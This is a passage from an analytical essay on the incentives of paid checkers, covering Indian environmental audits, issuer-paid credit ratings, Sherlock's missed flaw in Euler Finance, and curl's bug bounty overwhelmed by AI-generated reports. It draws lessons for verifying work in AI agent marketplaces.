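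The Environment Audit Rules of India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require random assignment of auditors across the country and leave the audit fee to separate guidelines. The rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, so it is unclear which audits will be assigned at random.

A marketplace for AI agents could copy all of these measures. If a check of the contract review costs $3, repeating one check in five adds an average of 60 cents per job. However, a second measurement of chimney dust nearly settles what the first should have been, whereas two verifiers with the same blind spot could both misread a contract and still earn the accuracy bonus.

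### Ratings that the issuer pays for

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a bond's issuer is to repay it. Until the 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. The three large agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, now charge the issuer, which can switch to another agency if it expects a better rating there. An agency typically collects its full fee only if the issuer goes ahead with the rating. The optional evaluator fee in ERC-8183's sample code creates a similar incentive to approve.

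Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested whether rating agencies favoured their better customers. They studied structured debt, for which a bank pools mortgages or other loans and sells claims on the pool in slices. The safest slices are repaid first, and the riskiest absorb the first losses. Each slice has its own rating, so to get one figure for each deal, Efing and Hau converted each rating into the extra interest investors usually demanded at that level and averaged the results. A lower figure means a better rating.

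They then compared 1,404 pairs of deals and agencies from 1999 to 2011. An agency that did one standard deviation more business with an issuer gave that issuer's deals a figure lower by 41% of the average. The comparison allowed for overdue loans in the pool, cash reserves, insurance and lasting differences between issuers. The favours were larger for complicated deals with many slices, where outsiders could less easily spot them. They were also larger in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, when few loans were failing and a generous rating was unlikely to cause embarrassment soon.

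The study measures only whether some issuers did better than others. If an agency inflated everyone's ratings equally, the method would not detect it. Cause and effect could also run the other way, with issuers sending more business to whichever agency already rated their deals favorably. In either case, an issuer's freedom to choose its agency would tend to produce flattering ratings. The results may describe Europe better than the United States, because only 52 of the 672 deals were North American.

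*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) gives evidence that ratings were too high in absolute terms. It uses one large agency's data on 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), a type of structured debt. The agency used its own model to calculate how much of each CDO qualified for AAA, the top rating, but awarded AAA to a larger share than that in 84% of cases. The average addition was 12.1 percentage points.

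Griffin and Tang found that the good reasons an analyst might have to overrule a model, such as an unusually experienced manager or extra insurance, did not explain the additions. CDOs with larger additions were also downgraded more severely later, so the analysts' judgement seems to have made the ratings less accurate.

The debt's true quality became clear only after investors had bought it. *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports more than 11,000 downgrades in 2007 and 2008 of securities that had been rated AAA. Slices of debt rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded, which may mean that issuers had shopped around and used the most generous rating.

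These studies don't show whether the ratings would have been better if investors had paid. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the gap disappeared once S&P charged them too. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise was a fifth of a rating category.

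*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers. It interprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign of better information. But an agency could both learn more from a paying client and rate it more leniently. The evidence that issuer payment corrupts ratings is therefore stronger for structured debt before 2008 than for ordinary company bonds in the 1970s.

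### Auditors who pay for what they miss

Software audits are closer to the work of AI agents. Before deploying a smart contract, a company usually hires a security firm to look for flaws that would let a thief steal the contract's funds. Most auditors lose only reputation if they miss a flaw. Sherlock, a firm that audits smart contracts, also sold cover against such thefts and backed it with a pool of staked money, so the people who funded the pool could lose money if an audit missed a flaw.

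Euler Finance, a lending service on Ethereum, was one of Sherlock's customers. In July 2022 a researcher known as Kankodu reported a flaw in Euler's code and received $50,000. To fix it, Euler added a function that let users donate money to the service's reserves, according to The Block's *Whitehat claims a bug fix inadvertently led to the $200M Euler attack*. The function did not check whether donors could still cover their debts after donating. Sherlock reviewed the change and missed the problem.

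In March 2023 an attacker stole about $197 million from Euler, according to Blockworks' *Euler Readies $1M Bounty on Crypto Hacker Who Stole $200M*. The attacker built large positions on Euler with flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single transaction. The attacker then donated away the money that backed one position and liquidated that position at a profit.

An audit covers the code as it exists at the time. Euler had worked with six security firms, but any firm that finished before Euler added the function that contained the flaw could not have found it. Buyers of AI work face the same problem when an operator changes the model after somebody has tested it.

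Rekt's *Euler Finance* reports that Sherlock took responsibility and agreed to pay a claim of $4.5 million. Sherlock had paid $3.3 million of this when The Block published *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance*. The loss was visible on the ledger, so no panel was needed to decide whether it had happened. But the $4.5 million covered only 2.3% of the loss. Euler's cover was capped at $7 million, and a further limit tied the payout to the size of Sherlock's staking pool.

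Roberts (2023) describes how a team working for Euler pressed the thief to return the money, and Euler recovered most of what it had lost. The penalty on Sherlock's pool therefore did little to compensate Euler. Its main value would be to encourage careful audits, but we can't tell from one missed flaw whether it did. The pool's backers may not be the people who read the code. In that case, the loss would make auditors more careful only if the backers demanded better work or took their money elsewhere.

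Sherlock had also offered a $500,000 reward to anyone who reported a critical flaw in Euler. The attacker could get almost 400 times as much by stealing. An honest researcher would still have wanted the reward, but none found the flaw in time.

Euler put its newer code through a public contest with $1.15 million in prizes, run by the security marketplace Cantina. Another $100,000 was set aside for formal verification, in which researchers try to prove mathematically that the code has certain properties. A contest attracts many more people to read the code than an ordinary audit does and rewards them for what they find, but it gives no assurance about flaws that every entrant missed.

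Sherlock itself has benefited from this approach. A contract connected to its staking pool had a flaw that could have let an attacker drain much of the money after a six-month wait. Trail of Bits, a well-known security firm, had recently audited the contract, but it was an outside researcher who found the flaw, and Sherlock paid a $250,000 reward.

### Bug bounties and the flood of AI reports

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who demonstrates a real flaw in a piece of software. This avoids much of the credence-good problem, because the buyer never has to pay for a report that no flaws were found, and the software's maintainers can usually check a reported flaw by reproducing it.

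They do have to read every report, though, including the false ones. Writing a convincing report once took enough skill and time to keep the number manageable. Language models reduced both to almost nothing, and many people began submitting whatever a model produced.

One of the best-known victims was curl, a free data-transfer program that a vast number of other products rely on. LWN, a news site about free software, describes several remedies tried by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer. He added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four admitted it, people stopped doing so. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming reduced the number of bad reports but didn't end them.

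The project announced in January 2026 that it would end its bounty, and did so on 1 February. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on Stenberg's blog, the useless reports then almost disappeared. But by April, curl was receiving reports at about twice the rate of 2025, which had already been more than double that of earlier years. About 15% to 16% described a genuine vulnerability, slightly more than in 2024, and many others described ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reporters seemed to be using AI.

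Better AI tools probably explain a good deal of the improvement in curl's reports after the bounty ended. The tools were improving quickly during those months, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. Curl also moved its reports to a different website and back again in that period, which makes the effect of removing the money harder to isolate. People kept looking for flaws in curl without a bounty, so money was not their only motive.

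Good reports also create work for maintainers, who have to fix the flaws. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. He also pointed out that criminals can use the same tools to find flaws and exploit them before overworked maintainers fix them.

A refundable deposit could keep a bounty open without attracting junk reports. Suppose a bounty pays $1,000, and a careless reporter's machine-written report costs 50 cents to produce and has a 1% chance of being right. Each report earns the sender $9.50 on average, so sending thousands makes sense. If reading a report takes $50 worth of a maintainer's time, the project spends $5,000 for every real flaw it finds in these reports.

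If reporters must deposit $20 and lose it when a report is worthless, the careless sender loses an average of $10.30 per report and stops. A skilled researcher who is right 60% of the time loses an average of $8 in deposits per report, which is little compared with the $600 in expected rewards. Opening new accounts doesn't help the careless sender, because each report needs its own deposit. Challengers' bonds in the Operator protocol and on Polymarket work the same way.

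However, if a project requires a deposit but pays no bounty, even a skilled volunteer would lose money by reporting. A project that keeps forfeited deposits also has a reason to reject valid reports. It could avoid this by returning the deposits of reporters who made an honest mistake and giving the other forfeited deposits to charity.

AI agent markets that let anyone dispute an output without posting a bond are likely to be similarly flooded with complaints, since a model can write complaints as easily as bug reports.

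### Which differences mattered?

| | Who pays the checker | Who chooses the checker | Who re-checks the work | When the truth comes out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | The factory | The factory | Rarely anyone | Seldom | 29% of readings falsely passed |
| Gujarat, trial | A central pool | Random draw | Independent engineers, for 20% of readings | Usually within weeks, if re-checked | About 5% of readings falsely passed |
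| Structured debt before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | The agency's own analysts, after the sale | Often years later, when loans fail | Better ratings for bigger customers |
| Euler's audits | Euler, with Sherlock's pool liable for part of a loss | Euler | Other auditors and bounty hunters | When somebody reports or exploits a flaw | Sherlock missed a flaw that cost $197 million |
| curl's bounty | The bounty's sponsor, only for a real flaw | Anyone may take part | The maintainers, for every report | Soon after a report, but not for flaws nobody reports | So many false reports that the project ended it |

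Only the Gujarat trial assigned its arrangements at random, so it is the only case where the new rules clearly caused the difference in honesty. The trial tested the rules as a package, so it does not show that randomly assigning auditors would work without re-checks, or that re-checks would work if factories still chose their auditors. The evidence for the accuracy bonus is weaker because it rests on timing.

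The ratings studies suggest that checkers are more lenient with valuable customers. They are weaker evidence about the effect of payment alone, because the issuer both paid the agency and decided whether to use it again. A seller who had to pay a fixed price to a randomly assigned checker might get an honest report. Gujarat's statewide scheme comes close to that arrangement, but J-PAL gives no figures for false reports under it.

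The inflated ratings were discovered late, whereas the honest audits were re-checked quickly. This fits the theory that a penalty deters less when it arrives later, but the two trades differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. The software cases are even weaker evidence about causes. Nobody knows whether Sherlock's auditors would have been less careful without a pool at risk, and curl ended its bounty just as the reports were changing for other reasons.
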